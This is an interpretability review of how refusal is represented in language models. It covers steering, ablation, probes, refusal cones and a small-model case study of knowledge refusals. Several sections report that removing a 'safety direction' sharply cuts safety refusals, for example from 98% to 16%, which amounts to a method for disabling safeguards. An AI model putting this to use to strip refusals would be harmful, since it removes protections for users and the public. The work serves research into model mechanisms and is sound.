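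Shuffled labels give a stricter comparison, as they do for the logit lens. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) refits its probes on shuffled training labels to check their accuracy. A steering test can add the direction from a probe fitted this way, at the same strength. If that also causes refusals, the effect comes from the activations or the fitting procedure, not the labels.

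Measuring refusal across a range of steering strengths, or doses, guards against relying on a single strength that happened to work. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* defines a refusal direction partly by a steady rise in refusal probability as the dose increases. The dose-response curve also shows where the model starts to break down. Itai and colleagues found that effects in Qwen3-4B tended to grow with the dose, but at their largest dose, 32, more than 10% of the answers collapsed into repetition or similar failures. Negative doses are also useful because adding and subtracting a real refusal direction should have opposite effects, while damage to the model may look much the same in both cases.

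Testing on held-out prompts can reveal directions that work only on the prompts used to find them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a vector to make a model's answers more accurate, and in small evaluations none worked consistently on new questions. One vector, trained by reinforcement learning, earned a higher reward during training but did no better than a random vector of the same size on 12 new tasks. New prompts can be too similar to the old ones. Itai and colleagues, for example, tested on 128 new pairs per category but built them the same way as the 64 they used to compute each direction.

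Finally, a vector might make the model refuse harmful requests more often by making it refuse everything more often. *Dr. No* (2026) shows how easy this is with models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. Adding a large constant to the logit of the "abstain" option gave near-perfect detection of unanswerable questions but lowered accuracy on answerable ones. Testing a steering vector on harmless prompts shows whether it increases refusal in general. If its effect depends on harm, it should produce more refusals of harmful prompts than adding a constant bias toward refusal does, at the same rate of over-refusal.

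*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering effects vary substantially between prompts and sometimes run opposite to the intended direction. Averages can hide these reversals, so experimenters should report how many prompts showed them.

### States the model never reaches

A direction can pass all of these controls without mediating refusal. Suppose the activation's component along the direction averages 3 on refused prompts and −3 on answered ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Adding 6 to the component on a typical answered prompt raises it to the refused average. Adding 20 raises it to 17, which is 14 standard deviations above that average. The model may then refuse, but perhaps only because a late neuron responds to values above 10 by writing "Sorry". Such a neuron couldn't explain ordinary refusals,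 because it would be inactive on every real prompt.

Arditi and colleagues added the unscaled difference in means, which moves the average harmless state exactly to the average harmful one. But the size of this shift is natural only at the token position where they measured it. Adding the same vector to every token of the prompt and answer may produce states unlike those the model normally produces.

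Steering is also a poor way to tell directions apart. If later layers respond only to the component along $\hat{r}$, adding $\alpha\hat{v}$ changes that component by $\alpha c$, where $c$ is the cosine between $\hat{v}$ and $\hat{r}$. A direction with a cosine of 0.5 would then cause refusals just as well as $\hat{r}$ at twice the $\alpha$.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues divided their four broad groups of refusals into 11 sets of prompts drawn from four public datasets. Six sets concern safety and policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two contain requests for things the model can't do, such as those that treat it as a person with a body. Two contain requests that are incomplete or can't be answered definitely, and one concerns over-refusal. For each set, they computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that call for a refusal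 and 32 harmless ones.

In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. These low values are not due to noise, since directions computed from different samples of the same kind of prompt had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and policy and one for missing abilities or information.

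The typical cosines may even overstate what the directions have in common, because ten of the 11 were computed with harmless prompts from the same pool. Suppose the average of that pool and the averages of the refusal sets all lie equally far from a common centre, in mutually orthogonal directions. Subtracting the harmless average from any two refusal averages then gives two differences with a cosine of exactly 0.5, because both include the harmless average. The kinds of refusal might therefore share little except being unlike the harmless pool.

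The steering test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The unsteered model had refused 50 of each and answered the other 50. At the strength in the main comparison, Gemma refused 92–100% of the harmful prompts and 93–100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction the experimenters added. Effective directions are hard to tell apart at rates this close to 100%, so their results at lower strengths are more informative. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless ones.

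| Source of the direction | $\alpha = 10$ | $\alpha = 30$ | $\alpha = 60$ | $\alpha = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Help with crimes | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Treating the model as a person | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |

The direction for treating the model as a person reached almost the same point at 60 as the crime direction did at 30. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions all act as one control knob, with nearly identical trade-offs between refusal and over-refusal. We would expect this pattern if later layers respond to one shared component and some directions overlap with it less than others.

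The pattern has exceptions. In Qwen, the direction from incomplete requests left both refusal rates near 50%, where they started. In Llama, small doses of the general safety direction were somewhat selective, raising refusals of harmful prompts from 44% to 58% and of harmless ones only from 26% to 31%. (By design, both starting rates should have been 50%, so these results and those in the table may not be directly comparable with the main test.)

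The reasons the models gave for refusing depended more on the direction. A judge model classified the steered answers to 25 harmful prompts per direction. In Gemma, steering along the direction for treating the model as a person always produced refusals that cited the model's limitations, while the advice direction always led to refusals on safety grounds. For example, when asked about stealing from an old lady, a model steered along the first direction replied that it was an AI assistant and not capable of stealing. The effect was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where safety was the most common reason for both directions.

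Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Removing the safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals, but the refusal rate stayed at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the four sets about missing abilities or information. Adding one direction can therefore cause refusals of many kinds of request, even if some refusals don't need that direction.

Another ablation test in the same paper complicates this conclusion. Removing the general safety direction reversed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals on a common pool of prompts it had refused, although about 65% of those prompts related to safety and policy. This is hard to reconcile with a sharp drop in safety refusals, and it makes the remaining non-safety refusals weaker evidence for separate components. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed most refusals in all three models, which suggests that the kinds share a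 large component.

Joad and colleagues also looked for this common part with sparse autoencoders. Averaging ten refusal-related features gave a steering direction with a similar trade-off, while random sets of features had much weaker and less regular effects. They also ranked 16,384 features in each of three layers for each of 11 kinds of refusal, and 878 to 893 of the top 1,000 appeared in all 11 lists. This overlap may be misleading because few features are active at any one position, so much of each list could be inactive features tied at zero.

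### Cones and independent directions

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* looks for refusal directions by gradient descent and finds whole regions of them. The search starts with several unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to each other and adjusts them until every combination

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

controls refusal. These combinations form a cone. The multipliers can't be negative, because subtracting one refusal direction could cancel the effect of another. The experimenters found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Directions sampled from the cones became less reliable as the number of dimensions grew, and larger Qwen models supported more dimensions.

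Steering alone could not establish that refusal has five dimensions. Suppose later layers respond to a single direction that runs through the middle of a five-dimensional cone. Every direction in the cone has a cosine of at least $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ with it, so adding any of them would cause refusals at no more than about 2.2 times the strength needed for the single direction. Ablation, the experimenters' main test of the cones, is stricter, because removing a direction with a cosine of 0.45 leaves 80% of the original difference.

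Directions at right angles can still depend on each other. Removing one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that layer, but a later layer may read the first and write the second. The experimenters observed this when they removed a difference in means and a refusal direction at right angles to it: removing either weakened the other in later layers. They therefore define a stricter property, representational independence. Directions $u$ and $v$ have it if, at every layer,

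$$\cos(x, u) = \cos(x_{\text{without } v}, u) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x, v) = \cos(x_{\text{without } u}, v),$$

where $x_{\text{without } v}$ is the state in a run with $v$ removed.

They found several directions that approximately meet this condition and affect refusal more than random directions do, though each new direction was less effective than the last. In Gemma-2-2B, removing several of them together had a larger effect than removing one. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not increase the effect. These results are better evidence for multiple mechanisms than a set of successful steering vectors would be.

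However, the search optimised all the directions for the same target answers, some of which came from steering along the difference in means. The paper acknowledges that shared targets may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. In another test, a specially optimised prompt reduced one of these components, though ordinary prompts may never do so.

### Abstention for three reasons

Itai and colleagues controlled the prompts more tightly. They studied ambiguous questions, questions about things the model can't know, and harmful requests, using pairs of prompts that follow the same template. For example, one prompt asks when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out, and the other leaves out the year, so that several films fit.

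Adding each direction to Qwen3-4B made the model decline more questions it should have answered, and subtracting it made the model decline fewer questions it should have declined. Directions from unmatched datasets had smaller effects at the same dose, perhaps because they contained more differences unrelated to abstention. Itai and colleagues chose the layers with the largest effects for their dose-response curves, so the curves look somewhat better than they would for a layer fixed in advance.

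The most effective directions had cosines of 0.09 to 0.19 with each other, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. Joad and colleagues typically found much higher values, 0.4 to 0.6, as we would expect if the shared harmless pool raised their cosines. But layer differences could also have lowered the cosines here, because the three directions come from layers 17, 19 and 20, and directions can rotate between layers.

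Despite the low cosines between the directions, steering with the direction for one refusal reason also affected refusals for other reasons. Subtracting the ambiguity direction reduced abstention on unknowable questions but barely changed refusals of harmful requests. The harm and missing-knowledge directions each affected both other categories. In one example, subtracting the harm direction made the model invent an actress for a film character that doesn't exist.

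It is therefore unclear whether refusal has a single mediator. All kinds of refusal might pass through one component, with each direction working because it overlaps with that component. Or several components might each carry part of the signal, in proportions that depend on the request. One could compare these explanations by patching in the natural values of two components, first separately and then together. If they overlap in a single mediator, patching both should close little more of the gap than patching the more effective one alone. Until someone has done this for a given model, it is safer to write "a mediator" than "the mediator" and to name the kind of refusal.

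### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Adding or ablating a direction can't show whether it represents harmfulness or the act of refusing. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. They compared the model's states at the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the template. At the end of the instruction, the accepted harmful requests were closer to other harmful requests, and the refused harmless requests were closer to other harmless ones. At the end of the template, the accepted harmful requests were closer to other accepted requests, and the refused harmless requests were closer to other refused ones.

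The differences in means at the two positions give a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. Adding either makes models refuse harmless requests, even though Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between them in Llama 2. To see what each direction changes, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

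An answer that stays the same could also mean that the refusal direction had no effect, so the harmful requests are more informative. The model normally answers "Certainly" to these, and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". If the direction were a danger signal, adding it should have pushed the model toward "Certainly".

A reader of Zhao and colleagues' post about the work objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer, so the direction had not produced a true refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that they named the "refusal direction" for its function, and that it may work shallowly by promoting tokens with a negative meaning. If so, even a successful steering test may be weak evidence of a general decision to refuse. *HARC* (2026) also treats the two directions as separable and proposes a fine-tuning method that couples them.

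### When a restored meaning does not restore refusal

*Question, Then Affirm* gives an example of steering with a dose taken from a matched prompt. The experiment tested Qwen3.5-VL-27B on 108 sets of three prompts: a harmful claim, the same claim as a question, and the question followed by "Yes". The model refused 29.6% of the direct claims, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the reaffirmed questions, so adding "Yes" recovered only about half of the refusals lost by turning the claim into a question.

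In 13 sets, the model refused only the direct claim. Its answers to the reaffirmed questions all endorsed the original claim, so the endorsement had returned without the refusal. The experimenters then added the remaining difference between the states for the direct claim and the reaffirmed question at the last 21 positions of layer 52, which restored refusal in 12 of the 13 cases. Adding the entire difference reproduces the direct claim's states, so this step is equivalent to activation patching and doesn't single out a direction.

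The experimenters split the difference into two parts. The part along the original shift between claim and question restored refusal in 11 cases, while the remainder and random vectors of matched size restored it in none. When they removed the refusal direction from the first part at the last two positions, that part restored refusal in only one case.

Whether an addition was large enough also depended on the prompt's starting state. The vector that restored 11 refusals of reaffirmed questions restored none when added to the plain questions, which had a smaller component along the refusal direction. Increasing the addition to make up the difference restored refusals in 11 cases, compared with one for a random addition of the same size. We can't say how often refusals in general work this way, because there were only 13 cases, all selected for the mismatch.

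The experimenters also averaged the 13 differences into one fixed vector. Adding it restored refusal in 11 of 15 new cases, while random vectors did so in at most two. It also made the model refuse two of 26 harmless prompts. When they averaged only the part of each difference that lies along the shift from claim to question, the resulting vector restored refusal in only two of the 15 cases, so a component that works for individual prompts may not make a good general steering vector.

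### Models that reason before they answer

Most refusal directions come from one position near the end of the prompt, but a reasoning model's chain of thought comes later and can influence whether it refuses. Yang and colleagues studied one such model, a version of Llama-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Steering had a much weaker effect when they kept the original reasoning fixed than when they let the model write new reasoning while being steered. Part of the effect remained when they stopped steering but kept the reasoning written during it.

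The model's written reasoning is another path from the prompt to the answer. A test that keeps this reasoning fixed measures only what the direction does through the activations, so the direction may still contribute to refusal even if the result is weak. Letting the model rewrite its reasoning adds the effect of the new text, and a strong result then doesn't show that the final answer depends directly on the direction. An experimenter who measures a direction at one position should run both versions before deciding how much of the refusal it mediates.

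The size of this difference probably varies between models. Itai and colleagues ran their experiments on Qwen3-4B while it generated its own reasoning, then repeated them with reasoning switched off. The effects followed nearly the same pattern in both modes, with average correlations of 0.94 for abstention and 0.93 for over-abstention.

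## One direction tested from probe to intervention in a small model

Kazei used a probe, the logit lens and steering to study refusals for lack of knowledge in one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, so the results of the three tests can be compared directly. Kazei did not test whether these refusals share a direction with safety refusals.

The test set has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 488 are meant to be about events after the model's training data ends, and the rest ask about earlier facts, some well known and some obscure. Kazei switched off the model's reasoning mode, so the first token it generates is part of the answer. The model answered 235 questions correctly and 402 incorrectly, and refused to answer 147. All the refusals were to questions about recent events, and nearly all began with "As of my knowledge cutoff".

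The model also graded its own answers, and it labelled them as refusals too readily. For example, it labelled as a refusal the false claim that there was no Secretary of the Treasury as of January 2025, which is not an admission of ignorance. A Gemini model with web search, applying the same grading rules, relabelled 38 of the 147 refusals as wrong answers.

### The probe and what the question text gives away

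Kazei saved the state at the last prompt position after every layer and trained probes to distinguish refusals from wrong answers. The best probe used the final normalised state and classified 89.4% of held-out questions correctly. Labelling every answer "wrong" would score 73.2%, so the probe appears to gain 16 points.

Much of that gain is possible without looking inside the model. Every refusal is about a recent event, and nearly every question about a recent event names a year, so a classifier can make a decent guess just by checking the question for "2025". Kazei therefore trained four classifiers on information about the question alone. The best, which used the question's words and word pairs, reached 82.0%, 7.4 points below the probe. On recent events only, where the date is less useful for separating the classes, the probe scored 87.0% and the best text classifier 77.4%.

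The baseline matters even more for a second probe, which predicted whether the model's answer would be correct. The probe reached 82.4% accuracy, but a classifier that saw features of the question and Kazei's own rating of the question's difficulty reached 80.0%. The probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model represents whether it knows the answer.

Two other studies show how misleading a probe can be without this comparison. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to tell whether a task called for deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning. It was 100% accurate, but each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, and a probe for the dataset was 100% accurate too. When they removed everything in the model's states that could be predicted linearly from the dataset, the number of answer options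 and the answer's length, accuracy fell to chance. It had to fall, because each dataset matched exactly one reasoning type, so removing the information about one also removed the information about the other. Probing with these data therefore can't establish whether the model represents types of reasoning or only differences between the datasets. In a steering test, which provides independent evidence, five of 20 random directions did at least as well as the direction between two reasoning types.

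Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels computed from their own hidden states. Earlier researchers had taken success at this task as a sign of introspection. Simple classifiers given only the input embeddings predicted the labels about as well as the models did, or better.

Because the model computes its state from the question, a good enough text classifier could in principle match any probe. Kazei acknowledges that the four classifiers probably underestimate what the text can reveal. The probe's 7.4-point lead therefore shows that a coming refusal is easier to read from the state than from simple features of the question. The lead also depends on the grader. With Gemini's stricter labels, the probe's lead over a word-based classifier fell from 7.7 points (in a slightly different comparison) to 3.9.

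Some margin was also to be expected at this depth, because the final state determines the first token and nearly all refusals start with "As", so that state has to contain information about refusal. Probes from layer 16 onwards came within one standard deviation of the best one. This result is more interesting because it suggests that the model has much of this information 12 layers before the end.

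### From the lens to the steering test

The logit lens's top tokens for the probe direction are ones the model usually opens with. Ten forms of "as" come first, the highest scoring 19.2, followed by "there" at 14.2.

For steering, Kazei used a second version of the direction, from a probe trained only on questions about recent events. Under the lens, the same words appear with higher scores (31.7 for "as"). Since these scores don't depend on a direction's length, the second version must align more closely with those tokens. The two versions have a cosine of only 0.33 (an angle of 71°), even though they come from the same layer and procedure, and the second probe's questions are a subset of the first's.

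Kazei added this direction once, at the last prompt position, between the last layer and the final normalisation. The test used 30 questions the model had answered wrongly, 30 it had refused and 30 it had answered correctly. The doses below are multiples of the state's average length, and the other figures are percentages of answers.

| Original answer | Outcome | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
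|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Begins with a refusal opener | 0 | 3 | 10 | 50 | 97 | 100 |
| | Refusal, according to the judge | 10 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 30 | 30 |
| Refusal | Begins with a refusal opener | 0 | 23 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Refusal, according to the judge | 17 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Correct | Begins with a refusal opener | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 63 | 100 |
| | Correct, according to the judge | 93 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 57 | 53 |

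At a steering strength of 0.9 times the state's length, 97% of the wrong answers began with a refusal opener, but the judge counted only 30% as refusals, and doubling the strength didn't help. For example, when asked who directed the 2024 film *Emilia Pérez* (Jacques Audiard), the unsteered model named Luis Llosa. The steered model began with "As of 2024" but still gave a wrong name, Miguel Ángel Martínez.

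Subtracting the direction turned most of the 30 refusals into wrong answers and only two into correct ones, so the model had rarely refused a question it could answer. Adding the direction on questions the model could answer often produced a refusal-like opening followed by the right fact. At the largest dose, every answer to these questions began like a refusal, but 53% were still correct.

### Why only a third became refusals

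Kazei explained the gap by making "As" the first token of the answer and letting the model continue, without changing any activation. The judge counted 11 of 30 results (37%) as refusals, compared with nine of 30 (30%) for steering and 27% when the first token was "No".

Kazei describes this match as consistent with the direction having its whole effect through the first token. The position of the intervention guarantees this. When the model generates its second token, it can use the prompt only through what each attention layer stored there, and each layer computes what it stores from the state entering that layer. Kazei adds the direction after the last layer, so the addition changes none of the stored information and can affect only the first token's logits. If steering and forcing produce the same first token, greedy decoding must then produce the same answer, so the small difference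 between 30% and 37% must come from cases where steering produced a different first token.

The direction therefore controls the choice of the first word, but not whether the model goes on to refuse. Steering the model towards an opener still led to refusals on questions it had originally refused, but mostly did not on questions it had originally answered wrongly. The openers were much the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in the states of earlier layers, which the intervention did not change. Kazei makes a similar distinction, describing the direction as a handle on where the model writes its commitment to refuse, not on the circuitry that computes it.

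The controls support the effect on the first word much better than the effect on whole answers. Kazei repeated the experiment at the same doses with three random directions and one from a probe trained on shuffled labels. At doses between 0.3 and 0.9 times the state's length, these controls produced openers on at most 40% of the wrong answers and judged refusals on at most 13% (four of 30). The real direction produced nine judged refusals out of 30 at the higher dose, but chance could explain a gap of that size in such a small sample.

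Subtraction gave a cleaner result. At a dose of −0.3, the control directions left 29 or 30 of the 30 refusals in place, while the real direction left 12. At −1.2, however, one random direction turned 16 refusals into wrong answers, so the largest doses can change behaviour regardless of direction.

Kazei also steered the model at layer 18 with the direction from the correctness probe. At the highest steering strength, adding and subtracting the direction each corrected 17% of the wrong answers, and the same few questions accounted for most of the changes. Since the sign made no difference, steering probably just disturbed the model.

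### Directions that classify and directions that steer

In this model, a direction's accuracy as a classifier is a poor predictor of how strongly it affects the first token. Kazei fitted another probe to the last layer's output before the final normalisation. It classified 88.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 89.4% for the probe fitted after normalisation. But steering with its direction at 0.9 times the state's length made only 41% of wrong answers start with an opener, while the direction in the main steering test did so for 92%.

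Some of the difference in effect may come from how Kazei converted the probe direction. The probe was fitted after the final normalisation, which multiplies each coordinate by its own gain, so its direction has to be multiplied by those gains to measure the same thing before that step. Kazei's conversion undoes the standardisation of the activations but leaves out the gain. The direction added in the main test therefore differs slightly from the one the probe measures at that point.

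The next candidate is the sparse autoencoder feature (one of 32,768) whose top lens tokens are also forms of "as". It was active on every refusal, but also on 49% of the wrong answers. It lies 81° from the original probe direction and about 76° from the version used for steering.

Kazei found a third direction by optimising a vector to raise the probability of refusal openers as much as possible at a small fixed dose. Its cosine similarity is 0.64 with the autoencoder feature and 0.22 with the probe direction. The table gives the percentage of 201 wrong answers that began with a refusal opener after each push. Kazei kept these answers out of the optimisation, but the probe was trained on them.

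| Direction | Dose 0.06 | Dose 0.12 | Dose 0.30 | Dose 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 17 | 22 | 35 | 92 |
| Autoencoder feature | 27 | 40 | 91 | 100 |
| Optimised | 34 | 54 | 100 | 100 |

The exact doses need some caution because, in a separate test on 30 wrong answers, the autoencoder feature produced no openers at a dose of 0.12, which is hard to reconcile with 40% of 201. With any of the three directions, though, the judge ultimately counted about 30% of the answers as refusals, as we would expect if the directions affect the rest of the answer only through the first token.

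Nearly perpendicular directions can have the same effect because only their influence on a few logits matters. The autoencoder feature and the optimised direction point more directly at the openers' rows in the unembedding, so a weaker intervention along them is enough. Their strength is a sign of closeness to the output, but it is not evidence that the model uses either one to determine whether to refuse.

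Kazei argues that the probe direction works specifically through its small component along the autoencoder feature. If so, the probe direction should need four times the feature's dose, because that component is a quarter of its length. In the 30-question tests, it needed only about twice the dose. Kazei accepts that the rest of the direction also promotes openers such as "there". Adding the probe direction without the shared component would show how much the rest contributes.

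A readable label and high activity on refusals are not enough to predict a feature's effect either. Another feature's top tokens are words of apology such as "Sorry" and "Oops", and it was active on 97% of the refusals. Kazei added it at doses where the opener feature would have changed every first token, but none of the 60 answers began with an apology. Counting only apologies would have missed the feature's effect at the higher dose, where 13 of 30 answers began with "There", including all eight that the judge counted as refusals.

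### Gemma and Llama

Kazei repeated the probe and the steering test in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. In Gemma, the probe beat the best text classifier by 16.3 points, a larger margin than in Qwen. Gemma's direction came from layer 19, so several layers remained to process the addition, and later tokens could attend to the results. This makes Gemma the better test of whether a direction can influence more than the first word.

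The largest effect in Gemma is the least trustworthy. Adding the direction at about six times the state's length turned 87% of formerly wrong answers into refusals, according to the judge, but subtracting the same amount also produced refusals in 40%, some after a garbled start. Kazei then reran the test at ordinary strengths. At 0.3 times the state's length, the direction turned 30% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3–7% for two random directions. At 0.9 times, it turned 40% into refusals, compared with at most 20% for the random directions.

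Subtracting the direction at these doses left at least 26 of Gemma's 30 refusals in place. In Qwen, a dose of −0.3 had been enough to undo most refusals. Gemma may have other ways to reach a refusal, or its later layers may restore what the subtraction removed, which no later layer could have done in Qwen.

Llama refused 475 of the 487 recent-event questions that it failed to answer correctly, which left only 12 wrong answers for the steering test. Before any intervention, all 12 began with a refusal opener, saying that the model was not aware of something, but then offered an answer anyway. The opener rate was therefore 100% and the judged refusal rate was zero. At nearly eight times the length of the model's state, adding the direction raised judged refusals to 75% and subtracting it raised them to 83%. Getting such similar results from opposite interventions suggests that they damaged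 the model's processing. Kazei never tried a dose below the length of Llama's state, so steering has not yet been tested fairly on this model.

The probe's margin in Llama was only 2.2 points on Kazei's questions, within the variation between test folds. With so few wrong answers, always predicting refusal is already 91.9% accurate. On balanced samples from two standard trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA, Llama's refusal probe beat the best text classifier by 18.4 and 25.4 points. Refusal can therefore be read quite well from Llama's states, but there is no good evidence yet that the direction controls it.

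### The upstream decision and safety refusals

An intervention after the last layer can't show where Qwen3-1.7B determines that it lacks an answer. Arditi and colleagues' search would have excluded this direction because it is too close to the output. Kazei leaves interventions at earlier layers to future work, but results from a larger model in the same family suggest which layers to test. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, Itai and colleagues found that questions about real and fictional things were furthest apart at layer 23, relative to the spread within each group. Their most effective direction for missing knowledge came from layer 19. Steering at that layer can affect the model's later computation as well as its first word.

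Two other studies from 2026 did compare refusals for lack of knowledge with safety refusals, but their results conflict. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* used 213 sets of four matched prompts, each with one prompt for each kind of refusal and an answerable version of both. In six models, the two difference-in-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy.

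Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?*, found almost no overlap between the safety and knowledge directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their cosine averaged 0.049 across layers and never exceeded 0.183. Removing the safety direction cut safety refusals from 98% to 16%, while the model still declined 88% of the questions it couldn't answer, slightly more than before. This is good evidence that the model doesn't need the safety direction to decline those questions. The low cosine is weaker evidence, because ablating the knowledge direction had little effect, so it may not be the direction the model uses to decline them.

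The choice of prompts probably explains part of the disagreement. In the matched sets, the unanswerable and unsafe questions shared templates and sensitive topics, such as finding someone's phone number, but the unanswerable ones asked about a person or thing that doesn't exist. A model might refuse some of the unanswerable questions partly for safety reasons, which would make the two directions more similar.

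Kazei's direction would be poorly suited to such a comparison. Older Qwen chat models often begin safety refusals with "As an AI", so at the last layer a safety direction could resemble Kazei's only because both kinds of refusal start with "As". A more informative test would fit both directions in the middle layers, remove each in turn and judge the complete answers.
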